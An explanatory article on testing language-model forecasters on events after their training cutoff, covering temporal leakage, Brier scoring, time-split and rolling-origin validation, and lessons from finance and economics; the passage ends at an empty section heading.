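# Testing Language Models on Events After Their Training Cutoff: What Time-Split Validation Can and Cannot Show

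## What is being held out when a model is tested on events after its training cutoff?

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Large models can answer questions, write software and estimate the probability of a future event. A model's *training cutoff* is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Events after that date look like a ready-made test of forecasting, because the training data cannot include their outcomes.

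Statisticians have long tested forecasting models in a similar way, by building them on earlier data and scoring them on later data they had set aside. Whether this method works for language models depends on what information the training cutoff excludes, which is less than it seems.

### Training data and test data

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its *weights*, until its outputs fit the training examples. Scoring the model on those same examples tells a tester very little, because a model that learned the general pattern and one that memorized each answer get the same score. Testers therefore usually set some examples aside before training and score the model only on those. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is this split between training data and test data.

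Holding out test material fails when the material gets into the training data anyway, which happens easily with models that learn from much of the public web. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability for a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company dropped it, and compares training on the problems to giving students the questions and solutions before the exam. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from three different developers, about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem; Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required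 a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter.

Holding out examples at random can also give misleading scores, even when no test example appears in the training data. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) shows this with daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. One model predicted whether the next day would be wet from only the station and the date, so it had no information about the actual weather. Its score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random wet day above a random dry one (0.5 is guessing). Tested on a random fifth of the records, the model scored 0.889. Trained on the years up to 1999 and tested on 2005 onwards, it scored 0.835, which was worse than the 0.859 from a table of how often it rains at each station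 at that time of year.

This happens because rain tends to fall on many stations at once. A random shuffle puts about 80 percent of the other stations' records for any test day in the training data, and a flexible model can work out from them that the day was wet. A real forecaster has no such records for tomorrow, and splitting by date keeps the test day's records out of the training data.

Text has the same property. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained on two sets of documents of equal size. One set stopped in September 2017, while the other included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models had to predict the same 2018–2019 articles, which neither had seen. The model trained on older text did 6 to 16 percent worse, depending on the collection, and its disadvantage grew the further the test month was from its training period. Training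 on other articles from the same months was enough to improve the newer model's predictions.

### Knowledge in the weights and text from a search

A language model stores what it learns in its weights. Facts about November 2025 are spread over the same numbers that hold grammar and arithmetic, so they can't be removed like a file. This makes the model different from a rule for picking shares, which an analyst can run on 2016 prices without any information from 2017 getting in. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, an explanatory post by a forecasting company, compares models with human traders, whom nobody tests on the past because a trader cannot say what she would have done before the Brexit vote as if she did not know the result.

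The weights do at least stay put. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the vast majority of providers do not change a model's weights after releasing it. Anthropic, for one, ships any updated version under a new model ID. Developers usually publish the cutoff too. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and warns that the models may not be aware of later events. (How far to trust such dates is a separate problem.)

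A search tool can give a model newer information without changing its weights, by fetching web pages and adding their text to the model's input. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes the purpose as giving Claude information "beyond its knowledge cutoff". This helps users, but it can invalidate a test on past events. FutureSearch gives the example of the New York mayoral election of November 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a July 2025 cutoff. Without web access, the model has to estimate who won. When it researches the candidates online, it finds the result.

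A tester has to keep later information out of both the model's stored knowledge and its search results, and the training cutoff only keeps it out of the first. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) identifies the same two routes.

### Three dates

Every test of this kind involves three dates: the training cutoff, the *as-of date* and the *resolution date*. The as-of date is the date a forecast is supposed to be made from, and the forecaster may use only information available by then. The resolution date is when the answer becomes known. These terms vary between papers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, uses "cutoff date" for the day the forecast is due, which is the as-of date here.

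In a hypothetical case, a city will elect its mayor on 15 March 2026. On 1 October 2025, a forecasting site posts a question about whether the sitting mayor will win. A tester later puts that question to a model that has a training cutoff of 31 December 2025 and no search tool.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The site asks the question (as-of date) |
| 31 December 2025 | The model's training data ends (training cutoff) |
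| 15 March 2026 | The city votes and the answer becomes known (resolution date) |

The model cannot have seen the outcome, since its training text ends 74 days before the vote. But the question dates from 1 October, and the model has three months of text that nobody forecasting on that date had. In that time, the mayor's strongest rival may have withdrawn, or a December poll may have put the mayor twelve points ahead. The model also has to forecast only 74 days ahead, compared with 165 for someone answering on 1 October.

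Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call the text from this in-between stretch "bridge data". They call a question "leakage-eligible" if it resolves before the cutoff and "clean" if it resolves after. The mayoral question is therefore clean, and the model has not seen its outcome unless someone has given it a search tool or trained it further on later text. But the model's forecast is still not equivalent to one made in October, because its training included bridge data.

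From here on, *leakage* means any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the forecast. Zhang and Stadie use the term more narrowly, for information about the outcome only. Under the broader definition, news of the rival's withdrawal in November counts as leakage in a forecast dated 1 October, even though it doesn't settle the result. The tester can fix this by moving the as-of date to 31 December, which makes everything the model learned in the autumn fair to use. If the tester keeps the October date, the model has an unfair advantage over people who answered in October.

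### Four kinds of test

Tests fall into four cases, depending on the order of the dates. The table uses the same model, which has a training cutoff of 31 December 2025 and no search tool.

| Case | Asked | Resolves | Could the training text contain the outcome? | The model's information, compared with a forecaster's on the day of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved before the cutoff | 1 October 2025 | 1 December 2025 | Yes | Three months more, possibly with the answer |
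| Asked before, resolved after | 1 October 2025 | 15 March 2026 | No | Three months more |
| Asked and resolved after | 1 May 2026 | 1 August 2026 | No | Four months less |
| Live | The day the model answers | Later | No, nobody knows it yet | Less, by the age of the cutoff |

In the first case, the model may remember the outcome, so a good score alone can't show whether it was forecasting. The second case is the mayoral election. In the third, the model is instead at a disadvantage, because by May 2026 a person reading the news has four months of information that it lacks. Testers often switch on a search tool to close that gap, and then they have to make sure that the tool returns nothing from after 1 May.

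In a *backtest*, the forecaster "predicts" events that have already happened and whose outcomes the tester already knows. A *live forecast* is recorded before anyone knows the outcome. The two differ only in when the tester runs the model. Suppose a question will be resolved in August. The model's answer is a live forecast if the tester records it on 1 May, but a backtest if the tester runs the same model on the same question in December. In the December test, the answer is already public when the tester chooses the questions and the search engine ranks its pages.

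Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard, but it takes months or even years, and developers who want to compare a new model with last month's will not wait that long. Most of the evidence on how well language models forecast therefore comes from backtests, though live tournaments now provide a check on them.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 80 percent is neither right nor wrong when the mayor wins, so testers need a way to mark it. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

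Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the model gives the mayor an 80 percent chance of winning and the mayor wins, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the mayor loses, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Testers average the scores over many questions. Suppose the model gave 80 percent to the mayor winning, which happened, 30 percent to a strike that did not happen, and 60 percent to a merger that fell through. The three scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.163. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 on each question, because 0.5 squared is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so 0.25 is a natural first score to beat.

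Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance, saying 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100 percent gives 0.30, and saying 50 percent gives 0.25.

Beating 0.25 can be very easy, however. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b, the share of such events that happen, has an expected score of b(1 − b). If 5 percent of the events occur, answering "5 percent" every time earns 0.0475 without any insight into individual questions. An average Brier score therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

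For that reason, testers often compare the model with a *crowd forecast*, the probability that a prediction market or forecasting community gave for the same question. Zhang and Stadie subtract the model's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive number means the model did better. If the crowd gave the mayor a 60 percent chance on 1 October, it scored 0.16 when the mayor won. The model gave 80 percent and scored 0.04, so the difference is 0.12 in the model's favor.

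Some of that 0.12 may be forecasting ability, but the model was trained on the autumn's news, which the crowd had not seen, so a mediocre forecaster with the December polls might have done as well. Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, leakage and *recency*, by which they mean legitimate knowledge that is richer for periods closer to the cutoff. The rainfall table only repeated the seasonal average, yet it beat a trained model on years that were not used to build the table. A language model could likewise do well on later events by predicting that sitting mayors will win, because they usually do. A high score on the period after a model's cutoff may therefore reflect forecasting, memory, more recent knowledge or a guess based on what usually happens.

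## Why do forecasters test on later data, and what does the test assume?

The problem with the rainfall records from Bangladesh is general. A random split into training and test examples assumes that the examples are independent, but records kept over time rarely are.

### Why shuffling misleads

*Cross-validation* is the standard way to get the most out of a limited dataset. A tester shuffles the examples and divides them into, say, five equal parts. She trains a model on four parts, scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five scores.

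Suppose a price changes each day by a random amount, independent of earlier changes, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Statisticians call such a series a *random walk*. The best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price, and the average squared error of that forecast is 1.

Now suppose the tester shuffles the days before splitting them. For about 64 percent of the test days (0.8 × 0.8), the day before and the day after are both in the training data, and a flexible model can predict the midpoint of those two prices. If the price moved by a into the test day and by b out of it, the midpoint misses by (a − b)/2, and the square of that miss averages 0.5. The measured squared error on those days is half what it would be in real forecasting, because the model can use the following day's price, which no forecaster has.

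*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a common objection that shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets turns forecasting into filling in missing values. It also mentions that shuffling could put all the Sundays in a sales record into the test set, so the model would have to predict Sundays without having seen one in training.

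### A later holdout and a rolling origin

The simplest remedy is to split the record by date, as the rainfall study did, and use the last part, the *temporal holdout*, only for testing. According to SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's online textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* suggests holding out about the last 20 percent of the record, and at least as long a period as the longest forecast needed. Someone who needs forecasts twelve months ahead would therefore hold out at least a year.

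A single holdout has only one starting point, called the *origin* or as-of date, so an unusual month just after it can decide the result. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that a poor model may beat a better one only because the series contains an outlier or a sudden change of level. Tashman (2000) reviewed how forecasters run these tests and recommended moving the origin forward, re-estimating the model each time, and using several test periods.

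Take 60 months of sales figures and a tester who wants forecasts one month ahead. She starts by training on the first 48 months.

| Origin | Month to forecast | Training data, expanding window | Training data, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 48 | 49 | 1–48 | 1–48 |
| Month 49 | 50 | 1–49 | 2–49 |
| Month 50 | 51 | 1–50 | 3–50 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Month 59 | 60 | 1–59 | 12–59 |

She ends up with twelve forecasts, each made from earlier data only. An *expanding window* keeps all the old data, which helps when the series is short. A *sliding window* drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one, which makes sense if sales five years ago followed a different pattern. Hyndman, in a post on R-bloggers (2011), calls the procedure "time series cross-validation" because it is the counterpart, for time series, of leaving out one example at a time.

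Re-estimating a small statistical model at every origin takes little compute. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters using machine learning models more often feed in the new data as input and retrain only occasionally. Most tests of language models involve no retraining. The tester keeps the weights fixed and moves the origin by changing the question and the accompanying news articles. A full rolling-origin test would need a separate model trained on data up to each origin.

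### Exchange rates and the random walk

The best-known result from a rolling origin is in Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). The major currencies had begun to float in 1973, and economists had built models that explained exchange rates from money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances. The models fitted quite well in the years they were built on.

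Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 on the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, and against a weighted average of currencies. They estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and made forecasts up to twelve months ahead. They then added the remaining data one month at a time, estimating each model again and making new forecasts at each step. They compared these forecasts with those of a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is.

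Meese and Rogoff also gave the economic models a large advantage. Forecasting next year's exchange rate from next year's interest rates normally requires forecasting the interest rates too, but they gave the models the actual later values. The models still had larger errors than the random walk. At twelve months, the typical error (the root mean squared error) for the dollar–mark rate was about 13 percent for the random walk and between 16 and 19 percent for the three economic models. For the pound, it was about 10 percent for the random walk and 14 to 15 percent for the economic models. The gap for the yen was smaller.

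Since the models had the true inputs, bad guesses about interest rates can't explain the result. The cause could be that the relationships changed after 1976, or that they were never there. But there is a less damning explanation, which Rubaszek sets out in his part of *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field. The average squared error of a forecast is the sum of three things:

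error = noise + variance + bias²

Bias comes from having the wrong model, and variance from having to estimate the model's parameters from limited data. A random walk has no parameters to estimate, so it has no variance of this kind. Rubaszek cites a proof by Ca' Zorzi and colleagues that a random walk tends to forecast better than even a correctly specified model with estimated parameters when a series takes more than two years to close half the gap to its average. Losing to a random walk on later data therefore shows that a model, as estimated, forecasts poorly, but not that the theory behind it is false.

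### Purging and embargo

Splitting by date takes more care when an example covers a stretch of time. Suppose a developer trains a forecasting model on resolved questions and tests it on questions asked from 1 July onwards. One training question, asked on 10 June, is whether oil will cost more than $80 a barrel on 20 July. The question is from before the split, but its answer is a fact about July. A model that has learned that answer has an advantage on a test question, asked on 5 July, about the price of oil on 25 July.

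*Purging* means dropping every training example whose outcome period overlaps the test period. The developer sorts the training questions by resolution date and drops the oil question. Marcos López de Prado developed the method in 2017 for finance, where models often predict returns over the following days or weeks, so neighboring examples share part of their outcome.

He paired it with an *embargo*, for tests in which the training data resume after the test period, as in cross-validation. Markets may take time to react to an event, so the days right after a test period still carry information about it. The embargo removes a fixed number of those days from the training data. With 1,000 observations, a 5 percent embargo removes the 50 observations after each test block. A plain later holdout has no training data after the test period, so it never needs an embargo, though it may need purging.

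Both methods leave less data for training. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) point out that removing too many observations may leave the model with too little to learn from, and its score then reflects the shortage.

### When ordinary cross-validation still works

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, is valid for purely *autoregressive* models, provided their errors are uncorrelated. These models predict the next value of a series using only its last few values. If a model already uses all the predictive information in those values, what remains is unpredictable noise, and seeing the noise from other days doesn't help predict it. In R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), Hyndman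 wrote that this case includes many machine learning approaches to time series.

The price example above breaks that condition because the model can look up neighboring days by date. An autoregressive model could use only earlier days.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the result for limited amounts of data. His argument starts from what happens when a tester leaves out one observation and predicts it. Write μ for the part of the observation that is predictable in principle, m for the model's estimate of it, and ε for the random shock. The squared error is then

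(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2με − 2mε

The first term is the same for every model, the second is what the tester wants to know, and 2με averages out to zero. Cross-validation therefore ranks models correctly, on average, if mε also averages out to zero, which requires the estimate to be unrelated to the shock. In a time series the two are generally related. A shock on Monday carries over into Tuesday's and Wednesday's values, which are in the training data, so the estimate for Monday partly reflects Monday's own shock. The exception in Lusompa's example is the last observation in the series, because nothing comes after it. Predicting it from all the earlier observations is an ordinary forecast.

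Lusompa agrees that the bias shrinks as the sample grows, but he does not measure its size. Cerqueira and colleagues provide better evidence of that. They set aside the last 30 percent of each of 62 real time series, used only the first 70 percent to estimate a model's future error in eleven ways, and compared each estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30 percent.

The best method depended on whether the series was *stationary*, meaning that its average, its variability and the links between neighboring values stay the same over time. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates on average. On the other 31, it was among the worst, and holding out later data worked best. Cross-validation tended to make models look better than they were, while the holdouts tended to make them look slightly worse. The published version, *Evaluating Time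 Series Forecasting Models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic, 2020), extended the study to 174 real series. Holdouts repeated over several test periods again did best when the series was not stationary.

This exception does not cover language models, although they are also called autoregressive because they predict each word from the words before it. Their training documents span many subjects and often describe the same events, and news data are far from stationary.

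### Does holding data out waste it?

Some econometricians think that forecasters hold out data too readily. A tester who scores a model on only the last 20 percent of her observations averages a fifth as many errors as she would with the whole sample. If the errors are independent, that average is about 2.2 times (√5) as uncertain.

Many economists distrusted relationships that held only in the data used to find them, because a researcher who tries enough variables will find one that fits by luck. Inoue and Kilian replied in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005) that a researcher can also try variables until one does well on the data held back for testing, so holding data back gives no special protection. If the tester corrects for the number of attempts, in-sample and holdout tests are equally good at rejecting false relationships, but the holdout test is worse at detecting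 true ones because it has less data. When a relationship fits the full sample and then fails on later data, the test may have had too little data to detect it.

Diebold, who with Roberto Mariano had devised a standard test for comparing forecasts, took a similar view in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). He distinguished comparing forecasts from comparing models. Forecasts published by a bank and a ministry can only be compared against what happened. But an economist who has two models and all the data would do better to fit both models to the full sample and penalize the one with more parameters, because splitting the sample discards information. Diebold still thought backtests were useful for showing how models would have done in particular episodes, such as a recession.

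Part of this has mathematical support. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2015) showed that a common rolling test of two regression models is equivalent, in large samples, to a test built from Wald statistics, which are ordinarily used to test a model's coefficients on the data used to fit it. The rolling test also requires the researcher to choose how much past data each forecast uses. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Inoue and Rossi, 2011) proposed methods that do not depend on this choice and applied them to exchange-rate models.

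These objections are strong for a regression with five coefficients but much weaker for language models. The alternative to a holdout is to fit the model to all the data and subtract a penalty for its complexity, but Hewamalage and colleagues note that counting parameters is a poor measure of complexity in large machine learning models. An outside tester can't refit the model anyway, and usually can't see its training data. She is like someone comparing the bank with the ministry in Diebold's example. The holdout also doesn't deprive the model of training data, because the developer had to stop collecting at some point. The loss of precision remains, because a recent model has few later events to be tested on.

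### What the score assumes

If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on 500 events from a later period, that score is a fair estimate of its error on next year's events only under certain conditions.

The forecaster has to be fixed before the tester looks at the outcomes. For a language model, this means the prompt and the search tool as well as the weights. If a tester tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, she has used the outcomes to choose the forecaster, and part of the 0.15 is luck. (Many teams using the same holdout in turn can cause the same problem.)

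No information from the test period may reach the forecaster by any route, which is what purging is for.

The test period also has to resemble the period in which people will use the forecasts, and no method of splitting can guarantee this. Hewamalage and colleagues write that if an abrupt change comes after the end of the test data, even a rolling-origin test will grossly underestimate the error. For example, testing a model of airline bookings on 2019 data could not have shown how it would perform during the pandemic. Hendry, in his part of *Forecasting*, names such unexpected shifts as one of the two main causes of systematic forecast failure, the other being wrong data about the present. Later data help when the change is gradual, because the end of the record may already show it.

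### The no-training-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, state the requirement about information as a formal condition for language models. They treat the model as a black box and consider what a researcher knows about its training data, which may be very little. The researcher has a collection of texts, such as news headlines about companies, and wants to know how well the model predicts something from each one, such as the company's share price.

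For each text r, let D be 1 if the researcher's test sample includes it and 0 if not. Let t be 1 if the model's training data include it and 0 if not. Let q(t) be the probability of that training status before anyone knows what the researcher sampled, and q(t | D = 1) the probability given that she sampled the text. Write ℓ for the model's loss on the text, for example its squared error. There is no training leakage if

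E[ Σ D × ( q(t | D = 1) / q(t) − 1 ) × ℓ ] = 0

where Σ adds up over all the texts and E is the average over the samples the researcher might have drawn. The part in the middle measures how far the choice of a text for the test changes the odds that the model trained on it. If it changes nothing, the ratio is 1 and the bracket is zero.

Suppose half the texts in a collection are in a model's training data, but a researcher picks famous texts, which have an 80 percent chance of being in that data. The ratio of the share in her sample to the share in the collection is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for texts in the training data and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the rest. If the model's loss is 0.05 on texts in its training data and 0.25 on the rest, its average loss is 0.15 over the whole collection but 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09 in her sample. Ludwig and colleagues compare this gap to omitted variable bias, the error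 in a regression when an unmeasured variable affects both the explanatory variable and the outcome.

A test on later documents meets the condition automatically. If the developer published the weights in March and the researcher uses only documents from April, none of those documents can have been in the training data. The probability that a document is absent is 1 with or without the sampling, so the ratio is 1 and the bracket is zero. Ludwig and colleagues recommend models with published weights for such tests because a company could keep training a closed model after releasing it.

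The formula is weaker than the condition Ludwig and colleagues describe in their introduction, which is no overlap between the training data and the test sample. The formula allows overlap as long as the sampling is unrelated to it. In one of their examples, a researcher draws economics papers at random from a complete collection and asks a model to predict their citations. Her random draw is unrelated to what the developer trained on, so the formula is satisfied even if the model has memorized most of the collection. Her score would then be accurate for that collection but tell her almost nothing about papers that haven't been written yet. For a forecasting test, the population of interest has to be future events, and the formula rules out memory only in that case.

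Ludwig and colleagues also looked for leakage in practice. In the much more convincing of their two tests, they gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. In the other test, they gave GPT-4o the bill descriptions and asked whether each bill had passed. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate, and they attribute this to training on the bills. But the accuracy is not evidence of memory, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6 and 94.0 percent.

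### Whether the date is what matters

An old document can still make a fair test. Ludwig and colleagues also give the example of confidential case notes that were never public. If no copy reached the training data, the condition holds regardless of when the notes were written.

Philosophers of science had reached a similar conclusion while arguing about *prediction* and *accommodation*. A theory predicts a fact if the theory came first, and accommodates it if the theorist already knew the fact and built the theory to fit. Most people find prediction more impressive, but it isn't obvious why the order should matter to the evidence, since the theory and the fact are the same either way.

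Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is new for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist designed the theory to solve, even if astronomers had known it for decades. The usual example is the orbit of Mercury, which turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this since 1859, and Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915. On Zahar's account, this was a real test because Einstein had not built the fact into the theory. John Worrall developed the idea into what philosophers now call *use novelty*, as opposed to *temporal novelty*. If a scientist uses a result to set a number in her theory, she can't count the same result as support for the theory.

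It can be hard to decide what counts as use. Einstein tested an earlier version of his theory on Mercury's orbit in 1913 and got the wrong answer, so he knew about the problem while he worked.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained the advantage of prediction in statistical terms in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A scientist who builds a theory from all the data may fit the noise along with the pattern. A scientist who predicts data she has not seen cannot have fitted the noise in them, so her success is evidence that she found the pattern. This advantage is only indirect. If we can inspect how the first scientist built her theory and see that she guarded against overfitting, knowing whether the theory came before or after the data may add no further evidence. Her theory may even be the better one, since she had more data.

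Nobody outside the company can check which data a language model learned from, and even its developer can't tell from the weights which documents shaped a given answer. Testers rely on the date of the event instead. The model very likely did not learn from an event after its training cutoff, but that is an inference, and it can fail. If a developer adjusts a model's prompt until the model gets last month's elections right, those elections no longer test the model, although they all took place after the cutoff.

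## How have clean date splits misled researchers before?

Finance, economics and structural biology all have well-documented cases in which researchers split their data correctly by date and still reached the wrong conclusion. Each case has a counterpart in tests of language models. In finance, for example, analysts adjusted trading rules to fit past prices, much as researchers now adjust prompts.

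### The best of many skill-less strategies

One popular trading rule is to own a share whenever its average price over, say, the past 10 days is above its average over the past 50. An analyst can test hundreds of versions of this rule on past prices by changing the two numbers of days. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how well the best version will appear to perform if none of them has any predictive power.

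They measured performance with the *Sharpe ratio*, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns and scaled to a year. Investors generally regard a ratio above 1 as good. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of 0, but the ratio measured over a single year varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it has a 16 percent chance of exceeding 1. If an analyst tries ten independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 percent.

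For N worthless strategies and one year of data, the expected score of the best is approximately

expected best = (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With ten strategies, Z⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Z⁻¹(0.963) is 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. So the analyst can expect to find a strategy that looks excellent but will earn nothing extra in the future.

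More data helps slowly, because the expected best shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, 45 worthless strategies have an expected best of 1. These figures assume that the strategies are independent, but versions of the same rule usually resemble each other, so the expected best of 45 versions is lower than the formula implies.

Inoue and Kilian pointed out that a later holdout gives no protection if the analyst uses it to pick the winner. Readers could correct for luck in that choice if the analyst reported every attempt, but according to Bailey and colleagues, analysts and academics rarely do.

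An analyst can also overfit a holdout by accident if she lets each result guide her next step. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label with two equally likely values. They split the records evenly between a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. She then combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier. It was right more than 63 percent of the time on both halves, although no classifier could beat 50 percent on new records.

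Simple arithmetic explains the 63 percent. About 32 percent of random attributes pass the size check in each half, so about 10 percent pass in both, and half of those have the same sign in both. That leaves about 5 percent, or 500 attributes. Each one's correlation with the label in the holdout averages about 0.015, but together they shift the classifier's total by about 7.5 toward the right answer, against a random spread of √500, or about 22. That shift is about a third of a standard deviation, which makes the classifier right 63 percent of the time.

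Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a *reusable holdout*. The analyst never sees the holdout and instead sends her questions to an algorithm that has access to it. If a result is about the same on the training set and the holdout, the algorithm confirms only that they agree. If the two differ, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about individual records that she can't fit their quirks, and in the experiment on random data this prevented the false result. However, the proof for this algorithm assumes that records are independent, and news events are often correlated. The method also needs a holdout that the analyst can't look up, which rules out public results such as those of last month's elections.

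Bailey and colleagues praise a simpler solution by the analysts Leinweber and Sisk, who made a live forecast. They presented a strategy at a conference and announced they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

For language models, the counterpart is the tester who tries twenty prompts on the same post-cutoff questions and reports the best score.

### Predictors that weaken after publication

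A real pattern can pass a fair test on later data but weaken once people know about it. Finance researchers have published many company characteristics, such as size and recent returns, that seem to predict which shares will do well. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies and followed each one past the end of its original data.

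For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the predictor ranked highest and selling short the fifth it ranked lowest. They then divided the returns into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

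The middle period separates two explanations for the decline. If the original patterns were only luck, the returns should have fallen to zero as soon as the original data ended, and publication should have made no difference. If the patterns were real and investors traded on them after reading about them, most of the fall should have come after publication. McLean and Pontiff found some support for both explanations. In a regression that compared each predictor with its own earlier returns, the average return was 26 percent lower in the middle period and 58 percent lower after publication.

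They treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some traders probably knew of the findings before a journal published them. The remaining 32 points are their lower limit on the effect of publication. Other evidence suggests that investors were responding to the research. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and returns were then lowest for the predictors cheapest to trade on.

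A researcher who used the middle period as a temporal holdout would have had a test with no leakage. But her estimate of 0.402 percent a month would have been too high for anyone who invested after reading her paper, because the later return was about a third lower.

If a tester publishes evidence that a language model beats a prediction market, traders can start using the model, and its advantage over the market should shrink.

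### Statistics that change after their date

Governments publish economic figures quickly and correct them for years afterwards. A forecaster in August 1968 had only the figures published by then, but an economist who tests a forecasting method on "1968 data" today usually downloads the corrected ones. Even if every observation is dated before August 1968, some of the information in the data comes from later.

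Croushore and Stark spent eight years reconstructing the data forecasters could have seen at the time (*A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, 2001). Their dataset contains a snapshot, or *vintage*, of the main US economic statistics as they stood in the middle of each quarter since November 1965.

The corrections can be large. Business investment grew by 5.7 percent a year from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994 in the 1995 vintage, but by only 2.7 percent a year in the 1999 vintage, largely because the government had changed how it adjusted for the falling price of computers and other equipment. Croushore and Stark (1999), in a working paper also titled *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that growth in consumer spending in some quarters changed by nearly 5 percentage points between vintages.

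But large corrections don't always distort a backtest. Croushore and Stark used a simple autoregressive model to forecast economic growth over the next year, making a new forecast each quarter starting in 1965. They did this once with the data available at each forecast date and once with the corrected data from August 1999. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the original data and 2.40 with the corrected data, so using corrected data did not make the forecasts more accurate.

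The choice of outcome data affected the error more than the choice of input data. The error of 2.38 comes from comparing the forecasts with growth as recorded in 1999. When Croushore and Stark compared the same forecasts with the figures available one year after each forecast period, the error was 2.67, and with the last figures before the next major revision, it was 2.80. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which published version to test forecasts against.

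Other forecasting methods are more sensitive to revised inputs. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch of the index of leading indicators, which combines several statistics that tend to move before the rest of the economy. The index predicted industrial production much worse with the data available at the time than with revised data. Statisticians had revised the index partly by changing its components and weights, which they could do after seeing how it behaved around past recessions. An autoregressive model of growth uses only past growth, so this kind of hindsight improves its forecasts less.

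A backtest of a language model has the same weakness if the prompt or the search tool supplies today's version of an old statistic or of a news article that its publisher has since corrected.

### Failures missing from the record

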